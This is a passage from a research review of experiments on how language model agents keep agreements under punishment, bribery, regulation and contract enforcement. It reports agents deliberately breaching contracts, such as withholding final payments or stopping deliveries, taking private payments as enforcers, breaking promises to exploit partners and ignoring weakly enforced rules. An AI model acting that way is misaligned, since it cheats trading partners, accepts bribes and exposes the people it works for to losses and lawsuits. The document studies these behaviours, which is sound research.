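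The manager saw every contribution in all three conditions, but the information the workers had about the manager's responses changed. The increases may therefore have occurred because the workers inferred that punishment was rare, although the researchers interpret them as cheating when no one is watching. The increases are also small. Five agents playing 20 rounds in each of five trials can send at most 500 public messages, so a rate of 2% represents at most ten broken promises.

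### Punishment by equals

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues let every group member punish the others. They adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people gradually moved to a group with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Before each round, each copy chose whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token.

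| Players | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama agents contributed as much as people did, but they hardly ever punished. Rewards are an expensive way to discourage free-riding in this game. In a group of seven, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Six tokens spent on punishment would more than cancel that gain, and the group would spend nothing if the threat alone deterred free-riding. To get the same effect with rewards, the group would have to give each contributor 16 tokens every round. The Llama agents' cooperation may therefore have owed little to the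 sanctions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length before answering contributed less than the other models, and that o1-mini often gave nothing. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI and date from early 2025 or earlier, and two were run only once, so the result may not hold for reasoning models in general. Uptake is a poor measure of whether an institution works, since o3-mini agents at the medium setting always joined the group with sanctions but contributed little more than half their tokens.

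Peer punishment failed more clearly in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Level-k theory ranks players by how many steps of strategic reasoning they carry out. Teo used six Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents played ten rounds and could anonymously punish one another after each round, again paying one token for every three removed.

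In comparable experiments with people, the option to punish raised contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. Among the Qwen agents, it lowered them at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. This may be partly because many agents punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Retaliation does not explain the misdirected punishment, because agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others in the next round.

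Teo also described the same sanction in different prompts as a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". No label consistently led to higher contributions, and he attributes the fall in cooperation to the cost of the sanction rather than its name. But in the final round, the 14-billion-parameter agents contributed 5.9 tokens when the prompt called the sanction "points" and 10.7 when it called it "punishment", a gap more than twice the effect of allowing punishment at all. When his program could not read a reply, Teo counted it as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more often than the data show.

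These results conflict less than they seem to with the Hierarchical Game, where agents cooperated more under a manager. Much of that improvement appeared with messages alone, and Teo's agents could not send messages. The two studies also measure different things. With punishment available, Teo's agents contributed between 7.5 and 13.6 tokens on average in the final round, which might well have counted as high cooperation under the Hierarchical Game's measure.

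Other differences could matter too. Teo's models were much smaller, and a manager with the sole power to punish cannot leave the job to others. Punishing contributors also weakens deterrence, as wrongful penalties do in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis. To find out which difference matters most, researchers would need to test the same models with a manager and with peer punishment, each with and without messages.

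### Enforcers who accept payments

When only one player can impose sanctions, the others also have only one player to bribe. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Five players received 10 points in each of 15 rounds, and one of them was the leader throughout. The leader could fine the others from a budget that cost it nothing, and no one received the fined points. In some games, the other players could also offer the leader private payments. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it.

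All agents had instructions to maximise their own earnings. Some leaders also had a responsibility to maximise the group's earnings, and some of these had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. GPT-5.6 Luna leaders fined free riders as follows when nobody else could see what happened:

| Leader's instructions | Average fine if the free rider offered nothing | Average fine if it offered a payment |
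|---|---|---|
| Own earnings only | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Own and group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A free rider gained 3, 5 or 7 points by keeping all 10, depending on how much the pool grew. A fine of 7.7 cancels any of these gains, but a fine of 1.8 cancels none of them. The comparison doesn't prove that payments caused the leniency, because members may have kept making offers mainly to leaders who were already lenient. But allowing payments did reduce members' contributions by 16.5% under leaders concerned only with their own earnings, and it reduced the group's earnings by 8.4%.

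Leaders told to help the group imposed only small fines, even on members who contributed nothing. A fine reduces the group's earnings at once, while any benefit comes later, so these leaders may be reluctant to punish. In Claude Haiku 5.5 groups without payments, members contributed an average of 6.2 points under leaders concerned with their own earnings, but only 2.1 under leaders told to help the group. Groups with self-interested leaders earned an average of 83 points per round. The others earned 66, not far above the 50 that a group would earn if nobody contributed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, however, groups earned slightly more when the leader was told to help the group.

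Baltaji and Varshney then showed everyone the past contributions, the offers to the leader, the leader's replies and the fines. In GPT-5.6 Luna groups whose leaders cared only about their own earnings, offers quadrupled and contributions fell by another 22%. When they added a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point per round, disclosure halved the other members' contributions and cut group earnings by 15%.

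Disclosure let members see that free riders who paid usually escaped with a small fine. Agents can come to expect more enforcement when they see punishment and less when they see corruption, which may explain why openness was associated with honesty in the Hierarchical Game and with bribery here. Bribery doesn't fully explain the effect of disclosure, because Claude Haiku 5.5 members almost never offered payments, yet disclosure still lowered their groups' earnings by 4.5% to 8.6% when the scripted player was present. Seeing one player contribute nothing may have discouraged the others.

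### Changing the chance of punishment

No published study appears to vary p alone for agreements between language model agents. The closest experiments concern either a company's obligations to a regulator or crime in a simulated town.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A state regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The prompts described three levels of enforcement:

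| Fine | Chance of an audit, as worded | Probability at which complying becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "Unlikely" | 100% |
| $4,800 | "Possible" | 50% |
| $7,200 | "Likely" | 33% |

Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine. It complied 34% of the time with the small, unlikely fine and every time with the large, likely one. Gemma 4 31B's compliance rate fell from 100% to 48% when the prompt mentioned the small fine, but five of the twelve models always complied whether or not the prompt mentioned it.

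The drop resembles the results of the experiments in which people stole more when the fine was small. Okamoto and colleagues argue that stating a penalty turns a prohibition into a calculation of costs and benefits. A simpler possible explanation is that a model assumes a serious penalty when a rule states none, and then learns from the prompt that the real one is weak. Information about enforcement against others also had a large effect. Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance with a neutrally worded, weakly enforced rule rose from 8% to 92% when it learned that another company had paid a fine.

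The fine and the likelihood of an audit rose together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of p from that of F. The likelihood was also described only in words, and different models may interpret "unlikely" differently. An agent that breaks a regulation to save its principal money may not behave the same way towards a trading partner.

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) varied the probability that a reported crime would be proven. Ten Grok agents lived in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate or steal from one another and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report these crimes. In one condition, the chance of proof ranged from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In another, a signed record of every action made proof certain. A proven report led to an immediate sanction. The prompts described these rules accurately.

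| Five runs per condition | No enforcement | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 |
| Crimes by everyone except the main offender | 39 | 18 | 9 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 |
| Proven reports | 0 | 17 | 11 |

Certain proof did not make punishment likely, because agents reported so few crimes. Dividing proven reports by crimes gives an enforcement probability of about 6% with uncertain proof and 4% with certain proof. The difference between the two conditions was therefore much smaller than expected from their rules, and in the opposite direction.

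One agent committed most of the crimes, partly because of the character its prompt gave it. In a later experiment, which let agents file reports from anywhere, the typical sanctioned agent committed its next crime within one game hour. The other agents committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, which is consistent with deterrence, but the numbers are small and vary widely between runs. Victims also had good reason to leave reporting to others, because after proven reports, offenders committed 61 crimes against the agents that had reported them.

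Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested a dishonest enforcer. They divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the central system that judged reports. When they programmed this system to cheat, it upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own organisation's agents, so p was zero for those agents, however large the penalty. It also upheld all 55 of its false reports against agents in the other organisations. A shared record that every organisation could check for itself prevented both problems in ten runs. The researchers had designed that record system themselves, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

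## Contracts carried out over time that either side can break

A supply contract can run for months, and both parties decide at every step whether to continue. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* studies this situation with ContractSim, a simulation in which two agents negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then spend eleven weeks carrying it out. No court or software enforces the terms. If one party breaks the contract, the other can respond only by ceasing to perform its own side.

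### Eleven weeks of payments and deliveries

One agent is a customer with $200 who wants pizza, pasta and soup every other week. The other is a caterer who makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. They have up to 50 rounds to agree on the price of each dish, the contents of each delivery and the size of each payment. The customer then pays in the six odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in the five even-numbered weeks. Either can do less than it promised. Once the contract begins, they can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds.

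The six versions differ in the value of the dishes, the supplier's starting cash and the reliability of its ingredients. In the least predictable versions, prices change from one delivery to the next, leftover stock spoils, and a supplier that orders x units is equally likely to receive any whole number from half of x to x. A supplier that orders two tomatoes has a 50% chance of receiving only one.

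An honest supplier can therefore break a contract through bad luck. To allow for this, the researchers treat a contract as a constraint on behaviour. Let τ be the full history of payments and deliveries, and let C(τ) be 1 if that history meets every term and 0 if it does not. The satisfaction probability of a plan is the chance that following it meets every term:

P_sat = Pr[C(τ) = 1].

Suppose a contract requires two bowls of soup in each of the five deliveries, and each bowl takes one tomato. A supplier that always orders two tomatoes has a 50% chance of fulfilling each delivery, so its satisfaction probability for the whole contract is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Ordering four guarantees at least two, which raises the probability to 100% but doubles the bill. In the study, a plan counts as compliant if its satisfaction probability is at least 95%.

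They also wrote three programs to use as benchmarks and as partners for the language models:

- **Rational complier:** chooses the most profitable plan that keeps the contract, and sticks to it even if the other side cheats.
- **Rational exploiter:** does whatever pays best against a complier. Since a complying customer pays even if no food arrives, an exploiting supplier takes the money and buys no ingredients. An exploiting customer pays nothing.
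- **Rational conditional complier:** keeps the contract until it sees a breach, then stops for good.

### Contracts that were hard to keep

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with one another and with copies of themselves. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but many of the contracts were poor. The average satisfaction probability was 90%, and 23% of contracts fell below the 95% standard. In 15% of them, at least one party could expect to do worse than with no deal.

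Contracts were worst in the least predictable versions. When the dishes were also worth little, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, compared with seven when the dishes were worth more.

The customer needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup per delivery, which are worth $21 to it in the low-value version. Making them takes two units of each ingredient, and to be certain of receiving two, the supplier must order four, which costs $24 at average prices. Some of the surplus may survive until the next delivery, but the margin is thin at best. In the high-value version, the same dishes are worth $35.

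Profitable contracts were possible even in the low-value version. A simple bargaining program, which starts with an ambitious target and gradually lowers it, found some. The researchers conclude that it outperformed the language models, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they ran the program with many settings and kept its best contracts, whereas each pairing's result is an average of three negotiations.

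None of the agreed contracts stated what would happen if a delivery fell short. When the researchers suggested adding such clauses, the agents wrote more of them, but the contracts did not become noticeably easier to satisfy.

### Breaching against a partner that complied

To study compliance separately from negotiation, the researchers wrote 180 contracts themselves and gave each one to a fresh agent. In the prompt, they falsely told the agent that it had negotiated the contract. Agents might keep commitments more often when they have really made them, as people did in Vanberg's experiment.

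The table shows how often each model breached first when its partner was a conditional complier. It also shows how many of these breaches another model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified as deliberate after reading the agents' reasoning and actions.

| Model | Breached first as customer | Deliberate | Breached first as supplier | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
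| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the least reliable customer, and Claude Opus 5 was the least reliable supplier. Claude deliberately breached in about 37% of its games as a supplier, compared with about 4% for Gemini, whose breaches in that role were mostly planning failures, such as running out of an ingredient. It is less clear which of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer were deliberate, because 63 of the 162 came without usable reasoning.

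As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke nearly every contract but still made 83% of its payments, almost exactly five out of six. It typically paid until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last instalment. This was the most profitable approach, leaving GPT-5.6 Sol with an average of $366 in cash and food. A customer that kept the contract as long as the supplier did averaged $344. A customer that never paid ended with $200, because a supplier that complied only if the customer did so delivered nothing.

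The breach rate stayed about the same when contracts were made easier to satisfy, with the satisfaction probability rising from 55% to 95%. Clauses that let a supplier make up a shortfall later did not reduce breach either. This is unsurprising for customers, who can always afford to pay. The test was weak for suppliers because the main experiments used a single random seed (one fixed starting point for the simulated prices and losses), which happened to be favorable. The conditional complier had to breach in fewer than 3% of its games as a supplier, so even the contracts that looked difficult were rarely difficult in practice. However, the favorable seed makes bad luck an unlikely explanation for the models' breaches.

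The models were better at protecting themselves. They nearly always stopped performing when the partner was an exploiter, although some took longer than others. As a supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing to customers that never paid. Gemini lost $11 on average and Claude lost $20, while a supplier that complied unconditionally lost $28.

The researchers also rewrote one of the least predictable versions as a contract for cleaning hotel rooms and as one for hosting AI models, multiplying all the amounts by 100 and 1,000 respectively. They describe the results as qualitatively consistent, but Claude's rate of breaching first, averaged over both roles and all partners, rose from 32% in catering to 44% in hotel cleaning and 57% in AI hosting. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 58% to 70%, and Gemini's hardly changed. Because the story and the payment sizes changed together, either could be responsible for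 the differences.

### The last-payment problem

One of the ContractSim contracts requires two pizzas, two pastas and two soups in every delivery. The total price is $180, which the customer pays in installments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. Each delivery is worth $70 to the customer, and the ingredients cost the supplier $24 at average prices if everything it orders arrives and nothing spoils.

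By week 11 all the food has arrived, so the supplier has nothing left to withhold, and the customer still owes $6. The customer ends up $170 better off than without the contract if it pays, and $176 better off if it doesn't. Stopping one payment earlier would save $7 but lose a delivery worth $70.

The supplier's temptation starts sooner, because most of the money arrives early. Suppose the customer pays on time until the supplier misses a delivery, and leave aside the contract's optional clauses about shortfalls:

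| Supplier stops before the delivery in | Payments received | Ingredient costs | Supplier's profit | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | $62 | $0 | $62 | −$62 |
| Week 4 | $130 | $24 | $106 | −$60 |
| Week 6 | $142 | $48 | $94 | −$2 |
| Week 8 | $173 | $72 | $101 | $37 |
| Week 10 | $174 | $96 | $78 | $106 |
| Never | $180 | $120 | $60 | $170 |

Keeping the contract is the least profitable choice for the supplier. By week 8 it has only $7 left to collect, less than the cost of a single delivery. In an example from the paper, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. This breach is inefficient because each missed delivery saves the supplier $24 but deprives the customer of food worth $70. When the customer keeps the last $6, the supplier loses only what the customer gains, so nothing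 is wasted.

Changing the payment schedule can't remove the incentive to break the contract. If the payment due after the last delivery is less than the cost of making that delivery, the supplier does better by not delivering. If the payment covers the cost, the supplier has a reason to deliver, but the customer can then gain the full payment by withholding it. In the example, paying $36 after each delivery would give the supplier a reason to make every delivery, but the customer could then gain $36 by not paying, up from $6.

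Smaller final deliveries would reduce the amount at stake, and an outside penalty with an expected value above $6 would give the customer a reason to pay. The parties would find it hard to protect a final payment by themselves, because it comes too late for the supplier to retaliate and is often too small to make the supplier refuse the contract. For example, a supplier that foresaw the loss of $6 would still earn $54.

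If both parties cared only about their own payoffs and knew this about each other, backward induction would lead the customer not to make even the first payment. The models did not reason this far, or did not expect their partners to. GPT-5.6 Sol kept paying until the end, when it cheated.

Models differ widely in how they behave at the end of simpler games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and about 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round.

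Models may also need enough ability to cheat at the end. Teo found no drop in cooperation in the final round among Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The largest model played differently when it knew that the game would end, but the change was not specific to the last round. Testing only small models could therefore make the end of a contract look safer than it would be with more capable models.

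### Telling agents not to breach

ContractSim then added a sentence to the agents' instructions. One version told them to avoid breaching first and to plan ahead so they would not be forced to. Another told them that they were in a repeated game and that they might lose future contracts with the same partner if they breached. With these additions, the rate of breaching first fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Advice to plan ahead that did not mention breach had no significant effect.

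The warning about future contracts works like the threat behind a relational contract, but no future contracts existed. The agents were told that they might lose business, but not how likely that was or how much the business was worth. Their response shows that such a threat can matter, but not how large it has to be.

Compliance lowered the agents' own payoffs. With both sentences in place, customers' payoffs fell towards that of the conditional complier, as expected when they stop keeping money they owe. The exception was Gemini, whose payoff stayed above this benchmark because it continued to breach. Suppliers' payoffs ended well below the benchmark. They may have bought extra ingredients to be sure of delivering, which would be an added cost on top of the loss of an unfair gain.

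A firm that wants its agent to honour contracts can therefore largely achieve this with a one-sentence instruction. But firms may not want to include it, because it costs them money and mainly benefits their trading partners.

### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

CT-Bench, the benchmark by Wyse and colleagues, also separates making a promise from carrying it out, but it adds contracts that software enforces. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Every square except the start and the goal is red or blue, and a player gives up a chip of the matching colour to enter it. One player begins with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the goal. Only players that reach the goal score, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

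Both players can finish alone on some boards, but only one can on asymmetric boards. On mutually dependent boards, each player needs two chips from the other.

In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips in advance. They promise to spend chips on a certain number of each other's later moves, and can refuse when the time comes. A player who keeps a promise gives up one chip, worth 5 points. Breaking it can leave the partner stranded with a score of zero instead of as much as 70.

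Each of the six models, all released in 2025, played against a copy of itself. Without contracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% of its promises, Llama 4 Maverick 13%, GPT-4.1 23%, Qwen3-235B 39%, Llama 4 Scout 53% and Qwen3-30B 94%. These figures include promises that a player could not keep because it had run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the first move:

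- **Code contract for squares:** the players agree on which squares each will pay for. A language model turns the agreement into a structured list, and both players must approve it. Software then transfers the chips automatically. A player that can't supply a promised chip scores zero for the whole game.
- **Natural-language contract for squares:** the players negotiate in the same way, but nobody converts the conversation into a list. Before each move, a language model acting as judge reads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that square. If it does, software transfers the chip.
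- **Code contract for points:** each player promises the other up to 20 points if it reaches the goal, and software transfers them at the end.

All three are free, and software carries out their terms, as in CoopEval. However, the contracts rarely cover everything the players need. Players can still promise to pay for moves the contracts don't cover, but nobody enforces those promises.

### Why contracts in ordinary language did worse

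With no contract, the players earned 77% of the highest possible joint score. The code contract for squares raised this to 89%. The points contract had almost no effect (78%), and the natural-language contract lowered it slightly, to 75%. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with the code contract for squares and 46% with the natural-language one.

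Misreading by the judge does not seem to be the reason. Wyse and colleagues checked the 1,155 moves it approved under contracts and found only three mistakes. This check would not reveal moves the judge wrongly refused, but there can't have been many, because the two kinds of contract paid for about the same number of moves.

The difference lay in how readily the players made further arrangements. On these boards both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, fewer than the two each player needed, so the players usually had to make further promises to finish. They proposed 3.0 further arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with code contracts, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 with natural-language contracts. When they declined to trade, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under code contracts.

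The players seem to have overestimated what their natural-language contracts covered. Gaps are easy to spot in a list of squares, but a long conversation may leave both sides thinking they have settled everything. Researchers could test this by also giving players the list and still having the judge decide each move.

The models also differ widely, which the average does not show. The table shows scores per player on mutually dependent boards, where the highest possible joint score is 70 per player. The share of broken promises is calculated across all boards.

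| Model, playing against itself | Promises broken | No contract | Natural-language contract | Code contract for squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 70.0 | 39.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 60.9 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 5.8 | 42.5 | 50.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its promises and earned the maximum without a contract, so enforcement could not help it. Both contracts for squares lowered its score. Qwen3-30B broke almost all its promises, and even the natural-language contract raised its score sevenfold. Contracts can therefore help or harm, depending on how trustworthy the parties already are. The exact figures are uncertain because most models played each board only once. When GPT-4.1 played each board five times, its finishing rate under natural-language contracts changed by ten percentage points.

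Pairing different models showed more clearly that, without enforcement, one model can exploit another that keeps its promises. When Qwen3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 with no contract, Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the code contract for squares, their scores rose to 65.2 and 48.5. Qwen also gained because code contracts gave it access to chips it could not otherwise count on.

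On asymmetric boards, the code contract for squares raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. This suggests that the stronger players bargained badly, because they could have finished alone and had no reason to accept a contract that left them no better off.

A version of the last-payment problem arises on some CT-Bench boards, where one player controls both squares next to the goal. That player can secure its own route and then refuse to spend chips on the other player's final steps. Without a contract, players in this position broke 30% of their promises. A points contract gives them a reason to help when their promised share exceeds the 5 points a chip is worth. With points contracts, the rate fell modestly, to 21%.

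### Two ends of enforcement, measured separately

ContractSim measures whether agents keep a contract that nobody enforces. CT-Bench measures how much better agents do when software enforces the contract. Neither study sets the chance of enforcement between 0 and 1.

The two studies also can't be treated as points on the same curve, because they use different games and models from different generations, and a breach does a different amount of harm in each. In ContractSim, withholding the last payment takes some money from a supplier that has usually made a profit, while in CT-Bench, refusing to hand over one chip can make the partner lose its entire score.

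ContractSim and CT-Bench could both be extended to model partial enforcement without much difficulty. ContractSim could fine a breaching party with probability p, and CT-Bench could carry out each contracted transfer only with probability p. ContractSim would be the better starting point for studying penalties, because its agents can already choose to breach. Under CT-Bench's code contracts, agents can breach only by running out of chips.

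### Disposition or obedience

Both studies instructed the agents to pursue their own interests. ContractSim told customers to maximise their own utility when performing the contract, and pointed out that a payment could be $0. The instructions in CT-Bench began, "You are a selfish agent who only cares about your own score." An agent that withholds its last payment under such instructions may be obeying them. The effect of the added sentences in ContractSim supports this interpretation, since a settled tendency to cheat would be harder to change.

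Obedience doesn't explain why models given the same instructions behaved so differently. A customer that only maximised its utility would withhold the last payment in every ContractSim game, yet the rate of breaching first ranged from 27% to 90%. In CT-Bench, one model broke 1% of its promises and another broke 94%. Some of the models that cheated less may not have noticed that they could gain by cheating, but this is unlikely for Claude Opus 5, which noticed it often enough as a supplier. It didn't refuse to breach in general either, so its restraint as a customer may mean that it interpreted the same instruction differently in the two roles.

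Affonso's results also suggest that obedience to instructions doesn't fully explain the models' choices. The study's sample prompt gives the payoffs, the number of rounds and the history of play, then asks for a choice. It doesn't tell the models to maximise anything, yet they ranged from never cooperating in the last round to cooperating more than half the time.

*The Pushback Paradox* (2026) offers a way to tell the two explanations apart. It uses two tests to place models on a scale from following instructions whatever the payoff to maximising the payoff whatever the instructions. Models of similar size and ability landed at different points on the scale, and one model's position changed after a single new release. More than half of the models followed instructions in a way that left them open to exploitation.

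A model that follows all instructions will keep or break a contract as its principal wishes, so it is only as reliable as that person. A model that maximises its payoff regardless of its instructions will ignore an instruction to be honest, but a large enough penalty should deter it from breaking the contract. The trading partner can't see the instructions and would need different protection in each case.

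ContractSim and CT-Bench gave every agent a self-interested instruction, so their results don't show what the models would do by default. But real principals will often give instructions much like ContractSim's. A manager who tells a purchasing agent to get the most out of a contract probably doesn't want it to leave the final invoice unpaid. On that reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's 90% result is a failure to understand what its principal wanted, and the same behavior would expose the principal to a lawsuit.

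## Investing before the price is settled: when a contract can be renegotiated

Agents in ContractSim could break a contract but could not renegotiate it. When a buyer can renegotiate, the seller may face the hold-up problem. If it expects the buyer to demand better terms later, it may decide not to spend money that it cannot recover, even if the investment would have left both sides better off.

### A seller that has to invest first

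*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in a one-off deal between two agents. A seller can adapt a product for one buyer, for example by fitting a seawater treatment unit to an aquarium's tanks. Adapting the unit costs the seller $8,000 and raises its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but no court can verify this, so a contract cannot make the price depend on it.

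Both parties first decide whether to take part, and both get nothing if either declines. The seller then decides whether to adapt the unit. What happens next depends on the contract:

- **No contract:** the buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or rejects it.
- **Fixed price:** the sale goes ahead at 15, whether or not the seller has adapted the unit.
- **Option:** the buyer may buy at 15. If it doesn't, there is no sale.
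- **Renegotiable option:** the buyer may buy at 15, or let the option lapse and name its own price, which the seller accepts or rejects.

Suppose there is no contract and the buyer offers 1 for an adapted unit. The seller has already spent 8 on adapting it, so it loses 7 by accepting and 8 by rejecting. It therefore accepts. The buyer can also get an unadapted unit for 1, which gives the seller a profit of 1. Adapting would turn that profit into a loss of 7, so the seller doesn't adapt.

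A fixed price makes the outcome worse. The seller receives 15 whether or not it adapts the unit, so it doesn't spend the 8. The buyer therefore expects to pay 15 for a unit worth 10 and refuses to sign, so the parties lose even the sale of the unadapted unit.

An option to buy at 15 solves the problem because the buyer will use it for a unit worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The seller therefore earns 7 by adapting and nothing otherwise. But if the buyer can renegotiate, it earns 21 by letting the option lapse and offering 1, compared with 7 by using the option. The seller accepts the offer for the same reason as before, so it again does better by not adapting.

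In theory, some options survive renegotiation. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) showed that an option can produce efficient investment if it lets the seller decide whether to deliver. Such an option would not help here, because the seller could deliver an unadapted unit and collect 15, just as under a fixed price. Yao and colleagues explain that such contracts work when the investment raises the investor's own value, for example by lowering its costs. In this case, the seller's investment raises the buyer's value instead.

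### People invested where theory predicts they would not

The four contracts come from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. The table shows how often both parties took part and the seller adapted the unit, both for these human pairs and for pairs of agents that used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Contract | Equilibrium prediction | People | Opus and Sol |
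|---|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

Under the fixed price, 46 of the 64 human pairs signed, and the seller adapted in 15 of those pairs. A buyer who signs gains 7 if the seller adapts and loses 5 otherwise, so signing benefits the buyer on average only if the chance of adaptation is above 42%. The actual rate was 33%, so buyers who signed lost about 1 on average. Two agents that refuse to sign create no joint gain, but every signed contract led to a sale, so the average pair still created a joint gain of 8.1.

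The renegotiable option raised investment from 41.5% to 67.2%, although a buyer without a contract could also have offered 15. Hoppe and Schmitz argue that standard models of fairness, in which people care about both sides' payoffs, cannot explain this increase. These models predict the same investment with or without the option, because the buyer is equally free to set the price.

Their explanation is that a contract acts as a reference point for what each side feels entitled to. A seller whose contract includes a price of 15 may feel cheated by an offer of 1 and reject it. Rejection costs the seller 1 and the buyer 21, so a buyer who expects it will offer more. Adapting is worthwhile for a seller who expects buyers to pay 15 for an adapted unit more than 57% of the time and to offer 1 otherwise.

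Other experiments with people support this account. Bartling and Schmidt (2012) found in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* that sellers' markups were 45% lower on average when the parties had an initial contract, although the strategic situation was the same. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder found in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* that contracts still acted as reference points when people could make informal agreements and revise the terms later. The threat of revenge can also protect an investor, but Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009) found in *Hold-up* that it did so only when the investor controlled the proceeds of the investment.

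### Agents followed the equilibrium

Yao and colleagues gave each agent the full rules and told it to maximise its principal's profit. Opus sold to Sol, Sol sold to Opus, and Sol sold to a copy of itself, in 96 business scenarios for each contract. A fifth condition had no contract but mentioned 15 as a commonly quoted, non-binding price, to test whether naming a price would by itself affect the agents.

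Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the ordinary option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a quoted price or a renegotiable option. With two exceptions, buyers that named a price offered 0 or 1. Under the fixed price, every seller signed and every buyer refused. Before play began, buyers put the chance of adaptation at 99% on average under the ordinary option and at 5% or less in every other condition.

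The 96 scenarios are variations on one game, so their uniform results show that the business setting made no difference. This is weaker evidence than 96 independent confirmations. The human figures come from a separate experiment with a different interface and real money at stake.

The results also do not show that agents would choose the option if they had an alternative. Every buyer signed it, but the only other choice was to earn nothing. At an option price of 15, the buyer earns 7. Without a contract, it would earn 9 by paying 1 for an unadapted unit, so a profit-maximising buyer would prefer no contract. An option price of 11 would leave the buyer with 11 and the seller with 3, so both would gain by signing, but the agents could not bargain over the option price.

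### Could something simpler explain the result?

No seller adapted the unit under the renegotiable option, so the main games could not show whether sellers were right to expect low offers. To test this, Yao and colleagues told new buyer agents that the seller had adapted the unit. All of them offered 0 or 1, and none used the renegotiable option.

Buyers that had played the opening stage themselves were occasionally more generous. Opus buyers offered at least 8 for an adapted unit in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and in 3 of 64 with the renegotiable option. But for each model and contract, the average offer for an adapted unit was at most 1.43 higher than for an unadapted one, far less than the adaptation cost of 8. The sellers had therefore judged correctly that adapting would be unprofitable. The few generous offers were more common without a contract, which is the opposite of the human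 pattern.

The reference-point account depends on sellers refusing offers that seem unfair. To test whether they do, the researchers told new seller agents that they had already adapted the unit, then offered them either half the cost of adapting it or a payment of 1. All 768 accepted, with or without a contract.

One result hinted at a reference point. In games where models gave decisions without written reasons, Opus sellers rejected 21 of 65 offers of 0 under the renegotiable option, compared with 2 of 96 without a contract. But the seller loses nothing by rejecting 0, and a buyer can avoid the risk of rejection by offering 1.

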